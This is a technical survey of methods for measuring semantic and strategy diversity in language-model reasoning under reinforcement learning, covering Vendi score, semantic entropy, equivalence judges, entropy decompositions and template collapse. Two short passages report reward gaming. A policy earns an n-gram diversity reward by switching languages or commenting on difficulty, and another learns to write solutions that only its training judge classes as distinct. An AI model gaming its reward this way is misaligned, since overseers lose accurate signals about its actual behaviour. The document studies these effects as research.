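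Garces Arias and colleagues used this formula for semantic diversity. Across 500 prompts with ten human stories each, the average was 0.645.

Differently arranged sets of responses can have the same average pairwise distance, D. Suppose four of eight responses express one idea and four express another, with a distance of 0 within each group and 0.7 between groups. Sixteen of the 28 pairs contain one response from each group, so D is 0.40. D is also 0.40 for eight responses that are all 0.40 apart.

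The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, separates these cases. It is an effective number built from similarities:

1. Put the similarities between all pairs of responses in an n × n matrix, with 1s on the diagonal.
2. Divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. They are never negative, and they add up to 1.
3. Take the exponential of their entropy: Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

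If similarity is 1 between responses in the same group and 0 between responses in different groups, the eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the responses, and the score is the effective number of groups. In the example above, the two-idea set scores 1.9 and the evenly spaced set scores 3.8.

Both measures fail if the embedding model scores nearly everything as similar. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions with summaries of the human replies. Average cosine similarity was above 99% for every model, while word overlap, measured by BLEU on single words, was below 8%. The researchers concluded that the models preserved the meaning but used different words.

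Their own examples cast doubt on this. When they asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named Amelia Earhart's disappearance. The summary didn't mention Earhart, but listed the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, among others. Its similarity to the answer was still 99.52%. A separate model classified only 3% to 9% of answers as following logically from the summaries. The low word overlap is also partly due to length, because the prompt asked for fewer than 50 words and BLEU penalises short texts.

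The likely cause is the choice of embedding. Krishnappa and colleagues averaged the internal vectors of RoBERTa-large, a general language model not trained to compare sentences. Vectors made this way tend to point in nearly the same direction whatever the text. If eight responses all have similarities of 0.99, their Vendi score is 1.07, even if they express eight different ideas. A quick check is to compute the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts. If that is also close to 0.99, the measure can barely detect differences in meaning.

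Vectors from better embedding models still depend strongly on topic. All solutions to the polygon problem mention vertices, diagonals and ten sides, so their vectors will be similar even if the methods differ. A solution that omits the division by two and answers 70 may have almost the same vector as one that answers 35.

Embedding models can also cut off long responses. The model that Garces Arias and colleagues used, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, ignores everything after the first 256 word pieces by default, while the human stories they selected averaged 312 tokens. For reasoning responses of several thousand tokens, the same setting would limit the comparison to little more than the restatement of the problem.

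### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in 2024 as a way to detect invented answers. If a model gives answers with many different meanings to the same factual question, it is probably guessing. On open-ended tasks, the same number can serve as a measure of diversity. Tan and colleagues follow the 2024 procedure:

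1. Sample several responses to one prompt.
2. Put the first response in a group of its own. For each later response, use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another, to compare it with a member of each existing group. If the two texts imply each other, the response joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Add up the probabilities of the responses in each group, and divide by the total for all groups.
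4. Take the entropy of the resulting shares.

Two responses belong in the same group only if each implies the other. "35, which is half of 70" implies "35" but not the reverse, so the two belong in different groups. A simpler version of semantic entropy uses the share of responses in each group. If ten responses form groups of six, two and two, semantic entropy is 0.95 nats, which is equivalent to an effective number of 2.6 meanings.

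The grouping can depend on the order of the responses. Suppose the program compares each new response with the first member of each group, and response B matches both A and C, but A and C don't match each other. If B comes first, all three join one group and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, C starts a second group and the entropy is 0.64 nats. Embedding methods that group responses by a similarity threshold have the same problem, and the number of groups also depends on the threshold.

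A less obvious problem is that step 3 can give more weight to less probable responses. The probability of a text shrinks rapidly with its length, so Tan and colleagues average the log-probability over tokens instead of summing it. For example, a 10-token response might have a total log-probability of −5 and a 100-token response a total of −10. The short response is about 150 times as probable, but after averaging, the weights are exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−0.1) = 0.90, so the long response counts for more. The result is no longer the entropy of the policy's distribution over meanings. Weighting each meaning by its share of the sampled responses avoids this, because sampling already draws probable meanings more often.

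The entailment model is a larger source of error. Tan and colleagues tested six models on 55 pairs of solution steps that three people had labelled, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 78%. Since 29 of the 55 pairs did not match, a model that always answered "no" would have been right 53% of the time, and three of the six did no better than that. They used the most accurate model, but they chose it on the same 55 pairs, so 78% is probably a slight overestimate of its accuracy.

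They also correlated semantic entropy with Self-BLEU on three creative tasks: everyday problem-solving (MacGyver), research ideas (HypoGen) and stories (BookMIA). Lower Self-BLEU means more varied wording, so a negative correlation means that the two measures agree:

| Model | MacGyver | HypoGen | BookMIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.37 | −0.35 | −0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
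| Qwen3 32B, non-thinking | −0.48 | −0.44 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3 32B, thinking | −0.15 | −0.44 | −0.06 |

The measures agree only moderately at best, and in one case the sign of the correlation is reversed. Tan and colleagues argue that this is expected if semantic entropy captures meaning and Self-BLEU captures wording, but errors in the entailment model would also weaken the correlations. Embedding similarity is also supposed to reflect meaning, yet its correlation with semantic entropy was only −0.05 for Llama on MacGyver and −0.02 for thinking Qwen3 on BookMIA, so at least one of the two measures must be missing much of the variety in meaning in those cases.

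These scores also measure variety among candidate next steps, which is narrower than variety among complete responses. At each step of a solution, the researchers sampled ten candidates for the next step, computed their semantic entropy, and continued from the most probable one. They then averaged the entropy across steps to get the final score.

### Equivalence judges

The third approach has a model judge directly whether two responses are equivalent. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a benchmark of requests with many good answers, treats two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. *NoveltyBench* labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025). The classifier sorts a model's responses to a prompt into groups of equivalent responses, and the number of groups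 is the score. *NoveltyBench* credits one author with labelling the data, so the boundary between "same" and "different" may reflect one person's judgement.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this benchmark to examine how GRPO affects diversity of meaning. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from chatbot users. The reward came from a model that scores quality, so this was not RLVR.

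| Model | Distinct meanings per prompt | Distinct 4-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| The same model after GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| The same model after GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% |

The number of distinct meanings in the smaller model's responses fell by three-fifths, while its n-gram score fell by about one percentage point. In the larger model, the n-gram score rose as the number of meanings fell. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce diversity of meaning without reducing diversity of wording, at least when the n-gram score is so close to its maximum.

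Li and colleagues also tried rewarding diversity during training. When they multiplied the quality reward by a classifier-based diversity score, the 8B model ended with 5.49 distinct meanings, compared with 3.59 when they used new 4-grams instead. This comparison favors the classifier-based score, because the training classifier learned from the same human labels as the benchmark's classifier. In competition mathematics, average accuracy was 22.5% with the 4-gram reward and 23.4% with plain GRPO. The policy often earned the 4-gram reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

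Equivalence also depends on the purpose of the comparison. One prompt in the study asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After diversity training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with different reasons each time. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully different, but a shopper who only wanted names would count three different answers.

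A researcher can give a general language model written criteria and ask it to compare responses, instead of training a classifier. This needs no labelled training data, but either kind of judge will make errors. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of pairs, whether or not the two responses mean the same thing. If a share d of pairs truly differ in meaning, the measured share will average 0.1 + 0.8d. A set with one meaning will score 0.1 on average instead of 0, and the gap between two checkpoints will shrink by a fifth. The ranking will still be correct on average if the error rate is the same for both checkpoints. It may be wrong if one checkpoint writes longer responses that are harder to compare.

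Grouping can magnify the errors. If the same judge compares a response with a new meaning to five existing groups, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A false match puts the response in an existing group, so the number of groups levels off too early for the most varied policies. Checking by hand a sample of pairs from each checkpoint would show how often the judge makes each kind of mistake.

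### A different "semantic entropy"

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained MiMO-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, once with GRPO and once with their own variant, HICRA. They reported that token entropy collapsed in both runs, while what they call semantic entropy stayed high. Semantic entropy was higher under HICRA, which also finished with better validation accuracy. Pass@8 soon levelled off and did not show a difference between the runs.

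Their semantic entropy has little in common with the measure of the same name from Kuhn and Farquhar. It involves no comparison of whole responses:

1. Extract every phrase of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions.
2. Embed the phrases and cluster those with similar meanings.
3. Keep the 20% of clusters that appear in the most solutions. The phrases in them are "strategic grams", such as "let's try a different angle".
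4. During training, count how often each strategic gram occurs in the policy's responses, and take the entropy of those frequencies.

The published list of phrases also includes single words such as "so", "but" and "now", which doesn't match the first step. Wang and colleagues removed 30% of the list at random, and the entropy curves hardly changed. So the result doesn't depend on a few phrases, but this test doesn't show that the phrases represent strategies.

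A policy can score highly on this measure while writing the same response every time. If that response contains ten different strategic grams once each, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If instead half the responses contain only one strategic gram and the other half contain only a different one, the entropy is 0.69 nats, even though the responses now vary. Longer responses have room for more strategic grams, and response length rose with this entropy in several of the training runs.

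The comparison between HICRA and GRPO has another weakness, because HICRA increases the advantage of every token in a strategic gram and so changes the frequencies of the phrases that the measure counts. Its higher semantic entropy may be a direct effect of that change. HICRA is also more accurate than GRPO on MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems (80.7% against 73.7%), but this doesn't establish that the responses became more varied in meaning. The MiMO-VL result shows that token entropy can collapse while the mix of planning phrases stays broad.

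### Does token-level randomness mostly produce rewordings?

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LaDi-RL* that ordinary reinforcement learning explores at the wrong level. A solution strategy is a property of a whole response, but the policy explores by varying individual tokens. It can easily replace "therefore" with "so" or rephrase a step without switching from an algebraic argument to a geometric one. Their method applies randomness to 64 vectors that encode a whole line of reasoning, then generates the answer text from them.

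To test this, they asked GPT-5 what share of sampled solutions to coding problems used distinct strategies:

| Method | Distinct strategies | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.29 | 60.6% | 76.4% |
| GRPO | 0.18 | 67.7% | 73.2% |
| LaVAE-RL (simpler sampler for the same kind of vectors) | 0.40 | 35.2% | 44.6% |
| LaDi-RL | 0.52 | 77.1% | 86.1% |

GPT-5 judged LaDi-RL's solutions to be more varied, but these results give weaker support to the claim about rewordings because the comparison has no measure of wording. The base model samples one token at a time, as the GRPO-trained model does, and scores 0.29, so the drop to 0.18 must come from GRPO training. LaDi-RL starts from a model that the researchers had already fine-tuned on a large coding dataset, and the comparison gives no diversity score for that model. LaVAE-RL's high score despite its poor accuracy suggests that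 failed attempts can also count as distinct strategies.

In one of the paper's examples, the task was to add n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on while the terms stay positive. Of ten GRPO solutions, seven used a loop, two used a formula and one used Python's built-in functions, so token-level sampling did find different methods, though unevenly. The five LaDi-RL solutions the paper shows include two methods absent from the GRPO solutions, recursion and separate formulas for odd and even numbers. However, one of the five incorrectly returns 16 instead of 12 for n = 6.

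The temperature test by Tevet and Berant bears more directly on the claim. Raising the temperature adds randomness at each token, and the n-gram measure correlated with temperature more strongly than human ratings did. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mainly changes form. Human ratings still correlated with temperature at 0.69 to 0.81, so readers did see more variety as it rose. Some of that variety may have been nonsense, such as the story ending "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was". The models were also much older than those in current RLVR research. Together, the two studies make it plausible that token-level randomness changes wording more readily than meaning, but neither measures how much of the added variety is rewording.

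### When to measure wording

Lexical measures are the right choice when the wording itself matters. They can detect phrases copied from a prompt or a training example, stock openings, and nearly identical responses. They also identify the shared phrase, so a reader can check it, whereas a high embedding similarity could come from copying, paraphrase or a shared topic. Because n-gram counts don't require a second model, two laboratories using the same texts and settings will get the same score.

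Low lexical diversity is also some evidence that responses vary little in meaning. Tevet and Berant observe that varying content without varying form is almost impossible, so a set of nearly identical texts rarely contains many ideas. The main exception is a fixed template in which one number or word changes the answer, which comparing final answers would catch. High lexical diversity does not imply that meanings vary widely, as the 70B Llama model's results after GRPO show.

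N-gram overlap can also reduce the number of responses a judge has to compare in a meaning-based measure. A researcher can first merge near-identical responses, as long as the merged responses have the same final answer and each still counts towards its group's share.

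## Counting solution strategies among correct responses

A policy can look diverse because it fails in many ways, as one inaccurate sampler may have done in the coding comparison by Kang and colleagues. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, argue that diversity matters only among correct responses. Measuring that diversity requires separating correct responses from wrong ones, then differences in strategy from differences in wording. Sequence entropy can be decomposed exactly using both distinctions.

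### Splitting sequence entropy by outcome

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, derive the split. Let Y be a complete response to a prompt, and let R be its reward, which is 1 if the checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. Anyone who knows Y also knows R, so the pair (Y, R) has the same entropy as Y alone. By the chain rule, the entropy of the pair is also the entropy of R plus the average entropy of Y once R is known. Therefore

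Sequence entropy = H_b(p) + p × H(successes) + (1 − p) × H(failures)

Here p is the probability that a response succeeds, and the binary entropy H_b(p) is the uncertainty about whether it will. H(successes) and H(failures) are the sequence entropies within the successful and failed responses.

Suppose training raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, while failures stay at 40 nats and successes at 20 nats:

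| Contribution (nats) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Variety among successes | 0.5 × 20 = 10.0 | 0.9 × 20 = 18.0 |
| Variety among failures | 0.5 × 40 = 20.0 | 0.1 × 40 = 4.0 |
| Total | 30.7 | 22.3 |

Sequence entropy falls by more than a quarter only because the policy makes fewer mistakes, and the correct solutions are exactly as varied as before.

Token entropy behaves similarly. If the software averages it within each response and then across responses, the logged value is p times the average for correct responses plus (1 − p) times the average for incorrect ones. If those averages are 0.20 and 0.30 nats per token, the same rise in accuracy lowers the logged value from 0.25 to 0.21.

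### Splitting successes by strategy

A response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yu and colleagues set such responses aside and group the remaining, valid successes by strategy. Each response has one strategy, so the same argument gives

H(valid successes) = strategy entropy + average entropy within a strategy

The entropy within a strategy covers wording, notation and every other difference between two solutions that share a core method.

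Strategy entropy is usually a tiny part of the total. Even three equally common strategies give only ln 3 = 1.1 nats. In the example above, assume that all successes are valid and that their 20 nats consist of 0.9 nats from strategy and 19.1 nats from wording. If the policy had lost all but one strategy while its accuracy rose, sequence entropy would have ended at 21.5 nats instead of 22.3. The entropy curves with and without this loss would be hard to tell apart, so strategies have to be counted directly.

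### Effective number and retention

If eight valid solutions to one problem use three strategies, split 5/2/1, the strategies' shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and their entropy is 0.90 nats. The effective number of strategies is exp(0.90) = 2.46, which is less than three because the strategies are not equally common.

Yu and colleagues measure change during training by *retention*, the effective number at a checkpoint divided by the effective number for the starting model. If a later checkpoint's eight solutions split 7/1/0, its effective number is 1.46. The starting model's is 2.46, so retention is 1.46/2.46, or 59%.

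Despite its name, retention would still be 100% if the policy replaced all three of its original strategies with new ones in the same proportions.

### Retention under six training methods

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 8,000 problems with six methods, using one random seed. Besides GRPO and DAPO, they tested:

- Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues designed to restrain updates on high-covariance tokens
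- EP-GRPO, which uses entropy to adjust the credit each token receives
- GTPO, which limits the entropy growth caused by penalising confident responses (an unrelated method has the same name).

Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones at all 12 endpoints. Part of this gap could arise because failures come more often from hard problems, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 40 to 57 problems per endpoint that had at least eight responses of each kind. The ratio of failed to successful entropy stayed above one at all 12 endpoints, and the confidence interval excluded one at all but the two GTPO endpoints. A rise in accuracy will therefore usually lower token entropy somewhat, even if nothing else changes.

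They estimated retention from responses to a fixed set of 200 prompts, and pass@64 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Method | 3B: retention | 3B: pass@64 | 7B: retention | 7B: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100% | 92.8% | 100% | 94.8% |
| GRPO | 94.2% | 93.0% | 89.6% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 91.2% | 88.8% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0% | 93.2% | 93.5% | – |
| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
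| EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 93.2% | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 83.7% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 89.6% |

The 7B Clip-Cov run failed late in training, when its responses reached the length limit without a final answer. Its retention figure is from a checkpoint before the failure.

Retention ranged from 83.7% to 99.9% across the trained models. Its Spearman correlation with pass@64 was 0.81 across the six 3B models (0.67 without GTPO) and 1.00 across the five 7B models with a score. Yu and colleagues call this association exploratory, which is fair for so few models. Many of the gaps in pass@64 are also small, and a gap of 0.2 points is a single problem. Four of the six 3B models had a higher pass@64 than the starting model despite a modest loss of strategies.

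Token entropy partly agrees with strategy retention. GTPO drove token entropy close to zero early in training and retained the fewest strategies at both model sizes. But the 3B Clip-Cov model finished with one of the lowest entropies and had the second-highest retention, 96.0%. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training but had slightly lower retention, 94.8%, although this 1.2-point gap comes from one seed and could easily be chance. The paper plots the entropy curves without listing final values, so an exact rank correlation cannot be calculated.

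GTPO's token entropy fell nearly to zero, but its effective number of strategies fell by only about 15%. This is possible because producing different strategies takes very little entropy.

The retention figures have no confidence intervals. Yu and colleagues report that their grouping of solutions passed an independent human audit, but they give no error rate. Averaging over problems can also hide larger losses, because a problem with only one feasible strategy has 100% retention regardless of training.

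### Effective entropy

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose a single number that ignores failures. *Effective entropy* is the usual entropy sum, restricted to correct responses:

H_eff = −Σ P(o) ln P(o), summed over correct responses o

They show that this equals

H_eff = p × H(successes) − p ln p

so effective entropy depends on accuracy as well as variety. In the earlier example, it rises from 10.3 to 18.1 nats when the success rate goes from 50% to 90%, although the successes are no more varied. Even if the entropy among successes had dropped from 20 to 15 nats, effective entropy would have risen to 13.6. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this mixing and say that strategy diversity needs a separate evaluation.

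The VEPO training method adds effective entropy, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the GRPO objective. This term pushes up the probability of correct responses, with a stronger push for less probable ones. A response can be improbable because it uses a rare strategy, but also because it is long or oddly worded. Higher effective entropy under VEPO is therefore weak evidence that the model uses more strategies.

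### Matching the number of correct responses

Counting strategies directly has its own problem with accuracy, because a policy that succeeds more often has more chances to display each strategy. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, give the formula. If a share q_c of correct responses use strategy c, the expected number of distinct correct strategies among K responses is

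Σ [1 − (1 − p × q_c)ᴷ], summed over strategies c

With the 5/2/1 split and eight responses, the expected count is 2.01 at 50% accuracy and 2.48 at 90%. The count can rise even as strategies disappear. If accuracy climbs from 25% to 90% while the split narrows from 5/2/1 to 7/1/0, the expected count rises from 1.37 to 1.62, though the effective number of strategies falls from 2.46 to 1.46.

Estimates of the effective number have the same bias, because small samples can easily miss rare strategies. Yu and colleagues do not say whether they equalised the number of correct responses between checkpoints. If they did not, the comparison favoured their trained models over the less accurate starting models, and the true retention may be lower than reported.

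The remedy is to compare the same number of correct responses to the same problems. Fu and colleagues did this for GRPO and VEPO, both starting from a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 32 responses to each MATH500 problem and kept the 441 problems on which both methods gave at least eight correct ones. The procedure was then:

1. Remove the final answers and pool the remaining reasoning from both methods, problem by problem.
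2. Convert each solution to an embedding with gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct.
3. Merge the closest groups of solutions repeatedly, measuring the gap between two groups by the average cosine distance between their members, and stop at a fixed threshold.
4. Draw exactly eight correct solutions per method and count the clusters they fall into, averaging over 10,000 random draws.

Two mathematicians, who did not know which method had written each solution, labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. The researchers used these labels to choose the threshold before comparing the methods. On held-out pairs, the clustering had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. If these scores refer to same-strategy pairs, as is usual, 12% of the pairs it grouped together used different strategies, and it separated 16% of the pairs that used the same strategy.

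| Eight correct solutions per problem | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective number | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Share in the largest cluster | 68% | 61% |

VEPO's gain was 0.37 clusters (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.50). With a different embedding model, it was 0.31. With solutions matched by length, it was 0.34, so longer responses do not explain it. A blinded audit found sound reasoning in about 93% of each method's responses with correct answers.

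This is much better evidence than effective entropy, but the confidence interval covers variation between problems, not between training runs. There is also no count for the starting model, so we can't tell whether VEPO added strategies or only lost fewer than GRPO did.

The clustering could also count unusual wording as a new strategy, especially when the training method rewards improbable text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether embedding distance, n-gram distance, Self-BLEU and two mathematical measures could identify which of two sets of solutions contained more strategies. The measures did well at distinguishing one strategy from two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four, which is the range where GRPO and VEPO differ. The human validation by Fu and colleagues partly addresses this concern, but separate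 error rates for each method would address it better.

### Do entropy bonuses add strategies?

Fu and colleagues also trained models with ordinary entropy regularization, which rewards uncertainty in all responses. Token entropy stayed higher than with GRPO, but the 7B model's average accuracy on six benchmarks was nearly the same (59.2% against 58.9% for GRPO), and its pass@32 was slightly lower (76.9% against 77.2%). Late in training, regularization could also reduce the share of sequence entropy that came from correct responses, which the researchers interpret as uncertainty spreading into errors. They counted strategies only for GRPO and VEPO, so their results don't show whether regularization added any.

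Yeo and colleagues come closer to an answer. They sampled from seven policies based on Qwen3-4B-Base until each had 32 correct responses to a problem, with a limit of 256 attempts. All seven reached 32 on 27 of the 123 competition problems. One language model summarised the strategy of each response, and a second grouped the summaries without knowing which policy had written them:

| Policy | Distinct strategies in 32 correct responses |
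|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.86 |
| GRPO | 1.74 |
| EntropyAdv (adds an entropy term to each token's advantage) | 1.91 |
| HAPO (emphasises high-entropy tokens) | 1.85 |
| 80/20 (updates only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy) | 1.90 |
| RLRT (rewards departures from a better-informed teacher) | 2.10 |
| EAPO (the researchers' own method) | 2.42 |

The three policies that simply favour entropy found about as many strategies as the starting model. EntropyAdv's lead over GRPO was about five strategies across all 27 problems. EAPO found clearly more strategies, although its final token entropy was lower than EntropyAdv's in the runs on Qwen3-4B. Like the collision rates, this is evidence against ranking methods by entropy, but the strategy counts and entropy measurements come from different starting models.

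The grouping did not depend entirely on one judge. When a different model regrouped the same summaries, the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings was 0.72, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement. But Yeo and colleagues did not check the groups against human labels, and both judges worked from the same summaries, so a poor summary could have affected both groupings.

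Whether an entropy bonus helps performance may depend on how many correct solutions a task allows. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus improved results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, but did worse than plain GRPO on MATH500. An entropy penalty had the opposite effect on each. They attribute this to Countdown puzzles having many correct solutions, which makes extra variety worth some loss of accuracy. However, these results are success rates, and they did not count strategies.

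### Rewarding variety directly

Some training methods reward variety in the responses themselves instead of entropy. Lee and colleagues tested three of these on Qwen2.5 models, counting the strategies in 16 correct solutions per problem. They used problems known to allow at least three strategies:

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
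| Reward for spread-out embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Reward for varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Reward for distinct equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every trained model used fewer strategies than its starting model. With the wording reward, responses stayed varied in wording, but the policy ended with fewer strategies than under plain GRPO. Between steps 25 and 100, wording became more varied, and 81% of the increase came from pairs of solutions that shared a strategy.

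GRPO reduced the strategy count by 22% for the 3B model and 10% for the 7B model. The 3B drop is much larger than the 6% fall in effective number that Yu and colleagues found for GRPO. The choice of problems may be one reason, since the count can fall only on problems with several feasible strategies.

The counts come from GPT-5.2, which Lee and colleagues checked against human judgements of 80 pairs of solutions. Two people judged each pair and agreed on 64 of them (80%). GPT-5.2 matched the final labels on 85% of all pairs, with two errors on the 64 pairs where the people agreed and ten on the 16 where they disagreed. It is therefore reliable only on the clearer cases, where people agree.

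A judge is also no longer a fair measure of diversity once it supplies the training reward. When Lee and colleagues rewarded the 3B policy for strategies that a Qwen model classified as distinct, the number of strategies fell by 18% according to that model and by 38% according to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. The policy had learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge classified as distinct.

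### Solutions a program can tell apart

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid judges altogether. Their benchmark, ModeBench, consists of tasks in which a program can both check a solution and identify which one it is. In graph colouring, for example, each valid colouring is a separate solution. In the Countdown tasks, solutions differ if they reach the target by different calculations.

They measure diversity as the probability that two correct responses use different strategies, or 1 − Σ q_c², where q_c is the share of correct responses that use strategy c. This is 0.53 for the 5/2/1 split and 0.22 for 7/1/0. Because it is calculated only from correct responses, it doesn't rise automatically with accuracy. It also changed by at most 0.01 when they sampled 32 responses per problem instead of eight.

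Diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons of Qwen2.5-3B before and after RLVR, covering three algorithms and five kinds of task, with five seeds each. In the Python tasks, the starting model solved 73 of 128 problems in more than one way. After training with a GRPO variant, it did so for as few as 22. A judge's errors or preferences cannot explain these results. However, some of the tasks measure something closer to variety in final answers than in strategies, because two different colourings of the same graph may come from the same strategy.

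Highly accurate models can also produce a narrow range of solutions. The frontier models that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested answered 99% of questions correctly, but two correct responses differed only 23% of the time. For the most varied model with under two billion parameters, that figure was 57%, and accuracy was 27%. Even with 512 responses per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol produced only one to four of the several hundred possible solutions to a typical Python task.

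### Why the leading strategy gains

RLVR rewards correct answers regardless of strategy, so it has no built-in preference for one correct strategy over another. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* attributes the loss of variety to sampling. In a group of eight responses, a correct strategy that the model uses 10% of the time appears at least once in 57% of groups, while one that it uses 1% of the time appears in only 8%. The more common strategy is therefore reinforced more often, which makes it even more common. In a small simulation that started with three equally likely correct outputs, GRPO ended up producing only one of them, and chance early in training determined which one.

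Gai and colleagues identify two biases in an idealised version of training with a penalty for departing from the starting model. Correct responses with a higher starting probability are more likely to be sampled and reinforced, and each reinforced response gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. Proportional gains alone do not narrow the range of strategies. If two strategies rise from 40% and 10% of responses to 72% and 18%, the ratio is still four to one and retention is 100%. In this idealised version, the loss of diversity has to come from correct responses that training never samples.

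If sampling is the cause, training on rare solutions after their first appearance should slow the loss of variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each correct solution the policy found and trained on the stored examples equally. In tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, this nearly doubled the effective number of solutions compared with a standard GRPO variant and raised pass@8 by 90%. Replaying examples in proportion to how often the policy had found them preserved fewer distinct solutions, with no overall difference in accuracy. The result supports the sampling explanation, and it means that higher accuracy does not have to reduce variety among correct solutions.

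## Sameness across prompts that entropy does not show

A policy can solve each problem in several ways and still write interchangeable reasoning from one problem to the next. Token entropy can't detect this similarity because it averages uncertainty over separate contexts. Self-BLEU computed within one prompt can't detect it either.

### Variety within and between prompts

Let X be a prompt drawn at random and Z the reasoning that the policy writes for it, with probability π(z|x). Averaging π(z|x) over all prompts gives p(z), the probability of seeing that reasoning when the prompt is unknown. For any prompt and response,

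−ln p(z) = ln[π(z|x) / p(z)] − ln π(z|x)

Taking the expected value of each term gives

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning pooled over all prompts. H(Z|X) is the sequence entropy for a single prompt, averaged over prompts. I(X;Z) is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt that produced it. Total variety is the variety that comes from changing the prompt plus the variety that remains when the prompt is fixed.

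Suppose a policy picks at random among four stock openings, whatever the prompt. Its entropy within each prompt is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. The pooled entropy is also 1.39 nats, so the mutual information is zero. The table compares this policy with three others on four equally common prompts:

| Openings the policy uses | Within a prompt, H(Z\|X) | Mutual information | Pooled, H(Z) | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
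| Four for each prompt, all different | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | Diverse reasoning |
| The same four for every prompt | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | Template collapse |
| One for each prompt, all different | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | Compressed reasoning |
| The same one for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

The first two policies have the same entropy within a prompt, so a log of token entropy would not distinguish them.

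The names of the four regimes come from *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, April 2026), a study of language models trained as agents. It focuses mainly on template collapse, in which reasoning still varies between responses to the same prompt but no longer depends on the prompt.

Collapse is easier to notice when entropy is low. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an image-reading model to play a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Later checkpoints wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" in different game states, even when that was wrong. The reasoning had lost all its variety, so falling entropy could have served as a warning.

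### Matching reasoning to its prompt

Mutual information is hard to compute exactly because p(z) is an average over every possible prompt. Wang and colleagues approximate it with the prompts in one training batch. They compute the log-probability of each reasoning trace (the text the agent writes before it acts) under every prompt in the batch, including the one that produced it. With eight prompts and 16 traces for each, this gives 1,024 scores.

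For instance, a trace written for the polygon problem might have a log-probability of −40 under that prompt, and −43 and −45 under two others. Averaging the three probabilities and taking the logarithm gives −41.04, so the trace's log-probability is 1.04 nats higher under its own prompt than under the mixture. If all three log-probabilities were −40, the difference would be zero. The average of these differences over all traces estimates the mutual information.

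A simpler proxy is *retrieval accuracy*, the share of traces that score highest under their own prompt. If the reasoning is unrelated to the prompt, the expected accuracy is one divided by the number of prompts. That is 1.56% for 64 prompts and 12.5% for eight, the number in each batch of the main experiments. An accuracy of 15% would therefore indicate near-total collapse with eight prompts but substantial dependence on the prompt with 64.

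A small batch also caps the estimate of mutual information. The mixture includes the correct prompt, so the average difference can't exceed the logarithm of the number of prompts, which is 2.08 nats for eight prompts. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes the same limit for a closely related estimate. A detailed solution usually makes it almost certain which problem it answers, so both proxies can stay near their maximum while the reasoning becomes much more formulaic.

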